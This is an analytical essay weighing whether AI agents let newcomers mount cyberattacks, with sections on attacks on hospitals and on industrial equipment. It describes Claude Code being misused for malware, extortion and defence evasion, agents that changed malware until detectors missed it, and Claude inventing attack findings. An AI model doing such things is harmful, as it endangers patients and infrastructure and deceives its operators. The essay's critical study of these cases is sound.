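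The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this suggests AI is making it easier for attackers to carry out more sophisticated operations.

Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% asked Claude to help build tools, usually malicious software, and 84% wanted help avoiding or disabling defences. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network, although 80% of users had misused the agent Claude Code. Moving between machines is the middle stage of an attack, where an agent could help a beginner most. However, the records stop in March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

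The finding most relevant to unskilled attackers is that users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score. Claude graded each user's skill from their requests and the tools they used. Guru and colleagues then compared that grade with the risk score after removing skill from it. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in graded skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The researchers believe the most dangerous users now stand out by how well they coordinate AI agents rather than by technical skill.

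### Problems with the numbers

Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they support this with the share of accounts that were riskier, which can rise whether the number of attackers rises, falls or stays the same. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of the 832 accounts came from the first half of the year and 232 from the second. The percentages they report would then mean that the number of riskier accounts fell by about a third, from 201 to 130.

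The accounts are not a random sample either. Anthropic investigated and banned others during the year, and Guru and colleagues chose these 832 because their records were detailed enough to match to the catalogue. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The scores could also have risen because Claude improved, since they include points for what the model can contribute. In that case the danger would have increased, but we couldn't infer anything about who the users were from the higher scores.

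The weak correlation with skill has a similar problem. Claude graded skill only from what people typed and which tools they used, so it may have underrated experts who wrote lazy requests and overrated beginners who pasted in somebody else's instructions. Random mistakes of this kind make a correlation look weaker than it is. For example, if Claude's grades correlated at 0.5 with people's real skill, a true correlation of 0.56 would show up as 0.28. Selection could weaken the observed correlation further if investigators noticed unskilled users only when they did something dangerous.

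Guru and colleagues also report seeing more users of low and middling skill ask for help with live attacks in the second half of the year. This is the closest the study comes to evidence of newcomers, but they give no number. Low-skilled attackers also aren't necessarily newcomers, since LockBit catered to such people years before Claude Code existed.

### The documented cases

Investigations of single attackers say more about who they were. The table lists nine that became public between August 2025 and November 2026.

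| Attacker | Made public | Reported result | Closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone extortionist | August 2025 | At least 17 organisations potentially affected | Existing criminal, probably |
| British ransomware seller | August 2025 | Ransomware on sale for $400 to $1,200 | Newcomer |
| Chinese espionage group | November 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | State |
| "JadePuffer" | July 2026 | One company's data locked or deleted | Unknown |
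| Russian espionage group | September 2026 | More than 20 organisations targeted | State |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | September 2026 | Data stolen from many companies | Existing criminals |
| Chinese students | September 2026 | About 50 organisations targeted | Trained newcomers |
| French-speaking hacktivist | September 2026 | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Possibly a newcomer |
| 3AM affiliate | November 2026 | 37 machines locked at British schools | Existing criminal |

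### States with more hands

The Chinese espionage group is the best-known case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People picked the targets and approved the important steps, such as going from exploring a system to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

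AI did most of a hacking team's work in this case. If people still had to do 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could handle five to ten times as many targets. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check everything. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Hughes and colleagues cite a rebuttal that points to a high failure rate in this kind of operation.

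The case offers little support for Anthropic's claim that less experienced groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The attackers had ample resources and professional coordination, and they had built their own software to direct Claude. However, they relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which makes the attack easier to imitate.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker it investigated had since adopted a similar way of working, and that anyone can download software that does much of the coordination. One attacker was a Russian group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state espionage group. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software, and altered the software until they no longer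 detected it. Defenders had relied on detection to slow such groups down, because people needed time to rebuild the software.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a similar earlier case, in which a skilled Chinese attacker used Claude at nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign and apparently broke into major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. AI may have made all these groups more productive, but they were already capable attackers.

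### Criminals who work faster

In 2025, a lone extortionist did work that would normally take several people. According to Anthropic, Claude Code helped the attacker break into networks and steal and sort data. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand and wrote a separate ransom note for each one. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000, and the victims included healthcare providers and emergency services.

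So AI can take over some of the business side of extortion as well as the hacking. But Anthropic does not report that anyone paid, and getting a victim to pay is harder than deciding how much to demand. The attacker had also given Claude written instructions about preferred methods. This suggests some experience, though a beginner could have copied them.

ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, was active before its suspected affiliates started using Claude. Anthropic reports that one of them broke into a software company, extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, and then collected login credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. The operators very often did not understand the systems they were in and left the details to the AI.

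This is an example of Schneier's gap between skill and ability, but within an established criminal trade. The affiliates had a feared name to use in their threats and ways to sell what they stole. Claude supplied neither, so a newcomer with the same agent would have had to find both.

The 3AM case is the most recent, and the one where the use of AI is least certain. 3AM is a ransomware-for-hire operation, and researchers first saw its software in February 2023. In September 2026 one of its affiliates attacked a group of British schools. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu infers from the timing of the commands that an AI model did part of the work. When a command failed, the attacker tried again within 40 to 101 seconds, whether the change was tiny or a complete rewrite, but took minutes to start a new task. That would fit a person choosing the tasks while a model wrote and corrected the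 commands.

Baciu's employer, the security company Bitdefender, never had access to the attacker's computer and cannot say which model the attacker used. A person may have been copying text back and forth between the model and the school's network. Bitdefender believes the attack required no skill or money that the attackers lacked (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate*). AI took over repetitive work, such as linking the schools' separate networks so that the attacker could reach all of them.

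Saving attackers effort can still lead to more victims. Anthropic points out that AI reduces the effort an attack takes while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so targets that used to be barely worth the trouble become worth attacking. These targets may include schools.

Some criminals who use AI think skill still matters. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers* summarises a report by the security company Check Point on The Gentlemen, a ransomware gang that used AI to help build its management software in three days. One member nevertheless warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

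### Possible newcomers

The British ransomware seller is the clearest example of a newcomer. Anthropic found that the seller seemed unable to write the encryption or fix problems without Claude, yet had been advertising working ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The report describes the product and the advertisements but no victims. Ransomware was already cheap to rent, so another supplier makes less difference than another person who can take over a network.

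The same report describes newcomers who committed fraud rather than break-ins. North Korea places workers in remote technology jobs under false identities and takes their wages to fund its weapons programmes. These workers used to need years of training at elite universities, which limited their number. The ones Anthropic studied appeared unable to write code or communicate professionally in English without Claude, but they held engineering jobs. This is strong evidence that AI can overcome a shortage of skilled workers, though a government had already organised the rest of this scheme.

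The Chinese students had more training. Two were undergraduates in computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic says the group's AI agents searched for vulnerabilities around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month. The group broke into an education company and a retailer and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Without AI, people at this stage of their careers would probably have been junior members of somebody else's team. AI seems to have let them work at a higher level sooner, which can add more risk than a much larger number of new hobbyists would.

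The French-speaking hacktivist is the most worrying of the possible newcomers. Working alone in the spring of 2026, this person attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The attacker stole about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and built a searchable website that exposed people connected with a political movement. Hacktivists with ready-made tools had rarely done lasting damage of this kind.

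Anthropic presents the case as AI turning a low-level hacktivist into an advanced threat, but the hacktivist may already have been a capable programmer. The person exploited a previously undocumented vulnerability and built a custom tool for finding exposed access keys. Claude helped develop the exploit, and Anthropic doesn't say what the person could do before using AI.

The hacktivist paid nothing for AI, because the campaign ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates also used stolen keys, which they found in victims' systems. Stolen keys let attackers avoid identity checks too, since the activity appears to come from the legitimate customer. Campus Technology reports that one criminal campaign took AI login details from more than 30,000 exposed configuration files, and that many attackers found open-weight models less capable and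 harder to run. However, Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, in the period.

### The attack that an agent ran

The ransomware attack of summer 2026 seems to be the closest case to an untrained person launching an attack by pressing a button. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents the original investigation by Sysdig, the security company that named the attacker JadePuffer. The AI agent broke into one server and used it to reach a second, where it locked 1,342 configuration records and deleted whole databases. It ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. After one failed login, it worked out what was wrong and sent a correction within 31 seconds, which Clark thinks is too fast for a person.

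None of the techniques were new. Clark concludes that the skill needed to run a ransomware attack has fallen to "whatever it costs to run an agent".

That goes further than the evidence. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a person chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also had an administrator's password to the victim's database, and that password had not come from the systems Sysdig observed. Somebody had probably stolen it in an earlier break-in. Access brokers sell such passwords, so a beginner could have bought it, but an experienced criminal trying out an agent could have had it already.

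The case doesn't show how skilled the attacker was. Losing the only key botched the ransom and looks like a beginner's mistake, but an expert who left everything to the agent might have missed it too. The model may have made up the payment address from memory, since it appears as an example in Bitcoin's documentation. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and Clark could not tell whether the attacker controlled it. The case is still good evidence that an agent can carry out most of a destructive attack on a poorly protected system.

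### Which effect the cases support

The cases give much stronger evidence of AI making existing criminals faster and states busier than of AI bringing in a wave of newcomers. Five of the nine attackers probably already had the skill or the organisation. Only the ransomware seller clearly lacked the skill, and that case has no known victims. The cases of the students and the hacktivist suggest something in between, where AI lets people with some technical ability do the work of a team.

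Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. CyberScoop repeats this in its headline, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. The cases do show individuals and small groups working on a scale that used to take a team, but these attackers were not necessarily unskilled. Anthropic itself notes that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and turned what they stole into money, and that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step.

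Nine cases can't show how common each effect is, and the way they came to light could make AI's effect look smaller or larger than it is. Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, and that they "aren't typical misuse", so a beginner who used an agent to steal from a dentist's office would probably be left out. But Hughes and colleagues warn that the companies behind such case studies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence as well as other work, and Sysdig and Bitdefender sell security products.

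Newcomers are also harder to recognise than criminals who work fast. To measure how much AI added to an attacker's abilities, investigators would need to know what that person could have done without it. They usually have only the attacker's requests or the traces left in a network, and must guess at the person's past from those.

### What criminals discuss

If AI had brought in many newcomers, some of them would presumably ask for advice. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) searched nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, an anonymous forum where the British ransomware seller had advertised. The search covered about 373,000 posts and comments from February 2018 to January 2026 and used 32 AI-related terms, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake".

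Only 1,102 of them, or 0.30%, mentioned AI. The rate had risen twentyfold since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but only from 1.4 mentions a month to 29. The hacking community accounted for 62% of the mentions. Over eight years, the community for attacking bank accounts had three mentions and the money-laundering community had five.

This pattern fits the banned accounts, whose users mostly wanted help with preparation. It also fits the view that criminals struggle with the parts of the business that AI has not changed much. Posts about laundering attracted more replies than posts about any other stage, which suggests that people still want advice from others on getting the money out. It was also rare for one account to cover the whole business. Of 50,761 accounts, 72% posted about only one stage of fraud, and 89 were active in all the later stages and at least one of the earlier ones.

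Counting words is a crude way to measure AI use, though. It misses people who don't mention AI or who use terms the researchers did not search for, and it can count jokes and complaints as use. The communities also deal mainly with fraud, which needs less hacking than ransomware does.

Hughes and colleagues, who read their forum discussions as well as counting them, found more use of AI, but mostly in unglamorous kinds of crime. AI had changed networks of fake social media accounts, search engine spam and some romance scams, which criminals had already largely automated. Many forum users asked for free access to "dark AI", models that sellers advertise as having no safeguards, but few discussed whether these products had helped them commit crimes. Most who adopted AI chose mainstream products, and Hughes and colleagues saw encouraging signs that these products' safeguards were having an effect.

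Both studies make a large influx of beginners before 2026 unlikely, at least among people who use forums. They are much less informative about the agents that have appeared since, because Dread's records end in January 2026 and Hughes and colleagues' last sample ends on 10 July, about six weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

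## What a successful attack does to a hospital

Even a few new attackers would matter if each successful attack did enough harm. Hospitals offer some of the best evidence of that harm because they record whom they treated, how long it took and who died.

### From a locked network to a harmed patient

Ransomware can cut doctors and nurses off from records, scans, prescriptions and test results all at once. *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022* (Van Alstin, 2026) covers attacks on US hospitals up to September 2026. Staff went back to paper in 58 of the 65 cases. Hospitals postponed treatment or appointments in 28 and diverted ambulances in 26.

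Working on paper is slower and removes automatic checks that catch mistakes. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries. In one, staff who missed a patient's allergy at admission were unlikely to discover it later on the ward. In others, doctors had to reconstruct chemotherapy doses from memory. Interrupted radiotherapy gave tumours time to regrow. The share of hip-fracture patients who developed pressure sores in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards.

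Straw and colleagues list 316 harms, but 184 came from Reddit posts, and some were dangers that may not have injured anyone. The list is therefore more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for estimating how often it does.

Some of the disruption comes from the hospital's own defence. In October 2026, the University of New Mexico's health system told staff to switch off and unplug their desktop computers, according to Greig (2026), in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*. The health system, which has the state's only top-level trauma centre, diverted ambulances for about two hours and cancelled outpatient surgery for the rest of the day. It began restoring its systems that afternoon. An attack that staff interrupt can therefore still disrupt a hospital, though perhaps for hours instead of weeks.

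### How much skill the worst attacks took

The table compares four well-known attacks with one of the most disruptive of 2026.

| Attack | How the attackers got in | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, British hospitals, 2017 | A worm that used a leaked US government exploit | Nearly 20,000 cancelled appointments |
| Irish health service, 2021 | A malicious email attachment | Nationwide loss of computer systems |
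| Change Healthcare, US, 2024 | A stolen password | Delayed payments and care across the country |
| Synnovis, London, 2024 | Reportedly preventable with two-factor authentication | 11,862 postponed appointments and procedures, and a link to one death |
| University of Mississippi Medical Center, 2026 | Unclear | 35 clinics closed for more than a week |

WannaCry used the most advanced tool of the five, but it was not aimed at hospitals and lasted less than a day. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* puts the cost to the National Health Service (NHS) at £92 million. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day during the week of the attack. They found no significant change in activity across the whole NHS and detected no increase in deaths.

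*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* seems to contradict this. Hospitals that WannaCry affected scored about seven points higher on a mortality index for 2017 (95% confidence interval 3 to 11). If 100 on the index means the expected number of deaths, as is usual, that would be about 7% more deaths over the whole year. WannaCry lasted less than a day, so it is unlikely to have caused that many. Hospitals with neglected computers may have had other problems too.

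The Irish attack began when an employee opened an email attachment, according to a review by the consulting firm PwC for the health service. The Conti gang locked the network eight weeks later, and restoring it took about four months.

Change Healthcare handles insurance claims and payments for much of American medicine, so after the attack on it, hospitals whose own computers still worked had trouble getting paid and getting approval for treatment. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported direct effects on patient care. The chief executive of UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, told Congress that the attackers had used a stolen password on a remote-access service that lacked two-factor authentication, and that the company had paid a $22 million ransom. The company eventually told the US government that the breach affected about 193 million people's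 data.

A cyber-attack hit Synnovis, which ran blood tests for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack* says the two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. They couldn't match donated blood to patients, so they used type O, which is safe for everyone, and this contributed to a national shortage. Recovery took more than three months. *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward* (Scroxton, 2026) reports that a trust well outside London, in Essex, confirmed only in 2026 that the attackers had also stolen its patients' data.

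In February 2026, ransomware hit Mississippi's only academic medical centre. *The University of Mississippi Medical Center hit by ransomware attack* (Muhammad, 2026) reports that the attack affected the centre's hospital buildings, medical schools and 35 clinics around the state. The centre lost access to its patient records and had limited use of phones and email. *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the hospitals and emergency rooms stayed open.

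The length of the outage and the number of hospitals that depended on the victim mattered more than the sophistication of the tool, and the most sophisticated tool did not cause the worst harm. An attacker can disable many hospitals through one supplier without breaking into any of them. The attackers of Change Healthcare, one such supplier, got in with a stolen password.

A beginner might not have been able to do the same. After getting in, the attackers still had to take over a large network, and the gangs involved had done this many times. But if AI agents can take over a hospital's network as well as they can a test network, a beginner with a stolen password could get much further than before.

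Lone attackers can also do serious harm without locking computer systems. Straw and colleagues describe a hacker in Finland who stole psychotherapy notes from the company Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients. The blackmail contributed to one patient's suicide.

### How many patients die

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives the most careful estimate of deaths. It combines a database of ransomware attacks from 2016 to 2021 with records from Medicare, the US government's insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. It focuses on patients already in a hospital when the attack began, because the hospital could not have anticipated the attack and sent them elsewhere.

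Patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, so the researchers used similar unattacked hospitals in the same state as a baseline. At those hospitals, patients still in hospital on the attack date were 2.8 percentage points more likely to die during their stay than patients from the previous five weeks whose stays had already ended. At the attacked hospitals, the gap was 1.2 percentage points wider.

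After the researchers adjusted for patients' age, illnesses and type of treatment, the extra risk of death was 1.27 percentage points. About 3.7% of all patients in the comparison died in hospital, so this is an increase of about a third. A second comparison, with hospitals attacked at least five weeks later, gave an increase of 38%.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger, since the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 points, an increase of 11% to 57%. The result also depends partly on two very large attacks. Without them, the first estimate is 1.15 points and its interval just includes zero, although the second comparison still shows a significant increase.

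*Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, put the increase at 21% or 36%, depending on the comparison, but found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some patients who died during attacks might therefore have died within weeks anyway, or the attacks might have kept dying patients in hospital when they would otherwise have gone home. The 30-day measure may also be too imprecise to show the effect.

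According to Straw and colleagues, Neprash's team estimates that the attacks killed between 69 and 76 Medicare patients in six years. The working paper counted 74 attacks on hospitals, which is about one death per attack. The range reflects only the choice of comparison, and applying the confidence interval as well would widen it to roughly 20 to 115. The estimate also leaves out younger patients and anyone an ambulance took elsewhere.

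This average is probably too high for attacks by newcomers, because most of the attackers behind it knew what they were doing. Many attacks on health organisations also don't visibly disrupt a hospital. The FBI received 460 reports of ransomware in the sector in 2025, according to Think Global Health's *Cyberattacks Hit U.S. Health Care Hardest*, while the count that Van Alstin reports includes only 12 attacks that year. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the first covers more than hospitals and the second covers only disruption that became public.

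### Why individual deaths are hard to attribute

Suppose 100 patients like those in the study are in a hospital when an attack begins. About four would normally die there. The study suggests that about five will, though nobody can tell from these figures which death was the extra one.

Investigators who examine a single case know the patient's history but can't observe what would have happened without the attack. After the Synnovis attack, a review at King's College Hospital found that several factors had contributed to one patient's unexpected death, including a long wait for a blood test result (Digital Health News, *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*, 2025). This is good evidence that the attack contributed to the death, but not that the patient would otherwise have lived.

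Counts of harm can also keep changing for months. In November 2024, local health officials reported 119 cases of harm from the Synnovis attack, none of them severe. By January 2025, the records included two severe cases, and in June officials confirmed that 170 patients had been harmed, according to The Independent. Some harm may never be recorded. In Straw and colleagues' review, some staff said that their employers had discouraged them from reporting problems during an attack and that they feared losing their jobs.

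### What happens at the hospitals nearby

When one hospital turns patients away, others have to take them. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) covers two San Diego emergency departments during the four weeks in 2021 when ransomware disrupted four neighbouring hospitals.

| Measure at the two departments | Four weeks before | Four weeks during |
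|---|---|---|
| Visits per day | 218 | 251 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 |
| Patients who left without seeing a clinician | 158 | 360 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 |

Despite these numbers, stroke patients in these departments did not wait any longer for a brain scan. The attack may not have caused all of the increase in visits, since the departments still had 239 a day in the four weeks after it.

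Straw and colleagues cite a more alarming result from another study of hospitals near one that was attacked. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. But 4.5% could mean one patient in 22, in which case the figure would change greatly if a few patients had fared differently. The initial 40% is also unusually high for such patients. The study is reason to worry about emergencies in which minutes matter, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

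Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths among all Medicare patients already in neighbouring hospitals. This makes sense if those hospitals have spare capacity, because the extra patients mostly cause longer waits. But if attackers hit several hospitals in the same area at once, each attack would remove some of the capacity that limits the harm from the others, so two attacks could do more than twice the damage of one.

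Rural patients have fewer alternatives. Another study by Neprash's team, cited by Straw and colleagues, found that the nearest hospital working normally was four to seven times further from attacked rural hospitals than from attacked urban ones. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes an October attack that forced a hospital in the small town of Falls City to send critical patients elsewhere and replace its computers and network. A small hospital may be an easier target for an unskilled attacker than a large one, though it may offer an extortionist little money.

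### Whether criminals spare hospitals

In March 2020, the gangs behind the Maze and DoppelPaymer ransomware told BleepingComputer that they would avoid medical organisations during the pandemic. DoppelPaymer's operators said that if they hit a hospital by mistake, they would unlock its files for free.

That September, attackers using DoppelPaymer locked the computers of the University Hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently thinking they were attacking the university. When the police told them they had hit a hospital, they provided a key. But the attack had already forced an ambulance to take a critically ill woman to a hospital in another city, where she died. News reports blamed the attack for her death, although German prosecutors later concluded that the delay had made no difference.

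Conti also gave the Irish health service a decryption key without payment, six days after the attack, but it continued to threaten to publish patients' data. Recovery took months even with the key, so handing one over does not undo the harm of an attack.

Other criminals saw hospitals as good targets because lives were at stake. McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that the Trickbot group targeted health care during the pandemic. BlackCat initially told its affiliates not to attack hospitals, but lifted the ban after the FBI disrupted its operations in December 2023. CISA reported that health care then became the gang's most common target. One of its affiliates attacked Change Healthcare in February 2024.

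By 2026, gangs were openly claiming attacks on hospitals. DysruptionHub's *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri’s Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (2026) reports that a group called Wallstreet claimed one such attack, though the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware caused its outage. In the FBI's figures for 2025, health care had more ransomware reports than any other critical sector, followed by manufacturing with 355. Health organisations may be more likely to report attacks, but there is no sign in these figures that many criminals avoid them.

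A wider pool of attackers would further weaken an already weak restraint. Gangs could expel an affiliate who broke their rules, though they often didn't, but nobody can expel a person working alone with an AI agent. That person might also let the agent attack any vulnerable system and learn only later that it belonged to a hospital. An attacker who regretted the attack would need a working key to undo the damage, and the agent in the JadePuffer case failed to save one.

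Scruples or fear of arrest could still keep many newcomers from attacking hospitals. But hospitals can't rely on either if AI gives the same abilities to people who want to cause harm, or who don't check what they are attacking.

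## Power plants and industrial equipment, from Stuxnet to AI-written tools

An attacker who wants to damage a power plant or stop a town's water has to change what the machinery does, unlike a gang that locks a hospital's records. Small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs) control most industrial machinery. An attacker who reaches a PLC may be able to send it new commands, but still has to know which commands would do harm and whether something else in the plant would prevent that harm.

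### Nuisance, shutdown and destruction

News reports tend to call any intrusion into a utility an attack on critical infrastructure, whatever its effect. Some intrusions are nuisances, in which attackers deface a screen or change a setting and staff fix the problem or run the equipment by hand for a while. Others shut down the service for hours or days but leave the equipment intact. The most serious destroy machinery that may take months to replace, or injure people.

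An attacker may be able to cause a nuisance without knowing anything about the plant. Causing a shutdown can also take little knowledge, since operators sometimes stop the machinery themselves, as Colonial Pipeline did. Destroying equipment is usually much harder, because engineers design plants to stop before they break.

Few cyberattacks are known to have destroyed industrial equipment. Germany's cybersecurity agency reported in 2014 that attackers had caused massive damage to a steelworks where staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly. In 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published video of a fire at an Iranian steel plant and said it had caused the fire. Stuxnet, the case researchers understand best, is older than both.

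### What Stuxnet did

Security researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. It targeted Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium gas at very high speed. The worm took over the centrifuges' Siemens controllers and made the machines run in ways that damaged them, while it showed the operators normal readings.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009, and most analysts think Stuxnet was largely responsible. The worm infected around 100,000 other computers but did almost nothing to them, because its destructive code ran only when it detected the equipment at Natanz. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has officially admitted this.

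Ralph Langner, a German specialist in the security of industrial controllers, published the most detailed analysis of Stuxnet, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, in 2013. He found two separate attacks, an early version that interfered with the gas pressure in the centrifuges and a later one that interfered with their speed. Langner argues that the attackers could have destroyed many centrifuges at once but chose to wear them out gradually, so that Iran's engineers would blame their own designs or workmanship. He estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by about two years, though others think the delay was much shorter.

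### What it took

Writing the worm was only part of the work. The attackers needed:

- **Intelligence on the plant**, including which equipment Natanz used and how its engineers had arranged it.
- **Process engineering**, meaning enough knowledge of centrifuges to damage them without an obvious accident.
- **Test equipment**, since nobody could be sure what the software would do to a centrifuge without trying it on one.
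- **Zero-days**, of which the later version used four, all in Microsoft Windows.
- **A way into an isolated network**, because the controllers at Natanz had no internet connection.
- **Time.** Researchers at the security company Symantec traced the project back to 2005, about four years before Iran replaced the centrifuges.

The attackers got in by infecting contractors who had legitimate reasons to bring files and equipment into the plant. Langner considers this much easier than breaking through the plant's own defences.

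Estimates of Stuxnet's cost vary widely. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported a figure of $1 billion to $2 billion, which some experts on the malware found implausibly high. On RAND's scale, $1 billion is the ceiling for OC5, the highest level.

Langner thinks well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. Much of that paid for test centrifuges running on real uranium gas, which the attackers needed for the subtler early version. An attacker who didn't mind getting caught could have skipped this expense. Langner expected that later attackers might even want their victims to know they had been attacked, and would have no reason to limit the damage.

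In her 2017 paper *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, Rebecca Slayton, who studies technology and international security at Cornell University, estimated what Stuxnet's attackers and Iran each spent on labour, equipment and repairs. She concluded that Stuxnet very probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran. She argues that whether attacking computers is cheaper than defending them depends on the goal, and that precise physical effects are expensive.

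She also estimated that both sides valued the stakes at about a hundred times what they spent. If so, a lower cost would hardly have affected the decision to build Stuxnet. AI that cuts the cost of sabotage may therefore matter less to a state with an overriding goal than to people who couldn't otherwise afford to try.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that turning access to a computer into a reliable physical effect is so complicated that it favours large organisations with intelligence services, engineers and laboratories. He disagreed with the many people who had taken Stuxnet as proof that computers let the weak attack the strong. He pointed out that the two countries behind it were both far stronger than their victim, and that they got a modest, temporary result from an enormous effort.

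Lindsay's argument fits Stuxnet well, but it is about a very ambitious kind of attack. Less ambitious attacks on industrial equipment may not require the capabilities of a state.

### Easier attacks since then

The table lists Stuxnet and its best-known successors roughly from easiest to hardest. The order is a judgement based on how much the attackers had to know and build.

| Attack | What happened | Kind of harm |
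|---|---|---|
| Intrusions into exposed water controllers, from 2023 | Defaced screens, an overflowing tank, short interruptions | Mostly nuisance |
| FrostyGoop, Ukraine, 2024 | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating for almost two days | Shutdown |
| Ukrainian electricity companies, 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Shutdown |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | About a fifth of Kyiv lost power for an hour | Shutdown |
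| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | A petrochemical plant shut itself down | Shutdown |
| Pipedream, 2022 | Investigators found it before anyone used it | None |
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2007 to 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges needed replacing | Destruction |

In 2015, attackers spent at least six months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies, then cut the power manually using the companies' own control software. Engineers restored the supply by driving to the substations and switching it back on. A year later, the same Russian military group attacked a substation near Kyiv with software that could operate the switches automatically. This attack was more advanced but had less effect. In 2019, Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, concluded that the attackers had also tried and failed to disable protective equipment, apparently so that it would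 not prevent damage when engineers restored the power.

Triton was the most alarming case because the attackers reached the controllers that safely shut down a petrochemical plant when something goes wrong. Without those controllers, an accident could have released toxic gas or caused an explosion. But the attackers made a mistake that triggered a shutdown, which eventually led to their discovery. The US government later blamed a Russian state research institute.

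Both cases support Lindsay's argument. Experienced state teams gained access to the right equipment but still failed to produce the physical effect they seem to have wanted. An AI agent would have to outperform those teams to produce such an effect for a beginner.

Pipedream, a set of tools for attacking several common makes of industrial controller, was almost certainly built by a state. The US agencies that announced it in April 2022 warned that its design would let less skilled attackers do what had previously taken more skilled ones. Such a toolkit is very hard to build, but less skilled attackers may be able to use one that is stolen or leaked, as the NSA's exploits were in 2017.

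FrostyGoop, a much simpler tool, turned off people's heating in January by sending ordinary commands that the heating company's controllers were built to accept.

The easiest attacks on the list needed no special tool. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at the water authority of Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. The device was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. The staff switched to manual operation. US agencies eventually found that the group had compromised at least 75 devices, including 34 in the US water sector.

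A pro-Russian hacktivist group made a water tank overflow in the small Texas town of Muleshoe in January 2024. When the US Treasury sanctioned two of its members that July, it said the group had briefly controlled industrial systems several times, but its lack of technical sophistication had so far prevented major damage. The group had the motive and the access, but apparently didn't know how to use the controls to do serious harm. The Treasury's statement is about as close as the record comes to saying directly that skill was the limiting factor.

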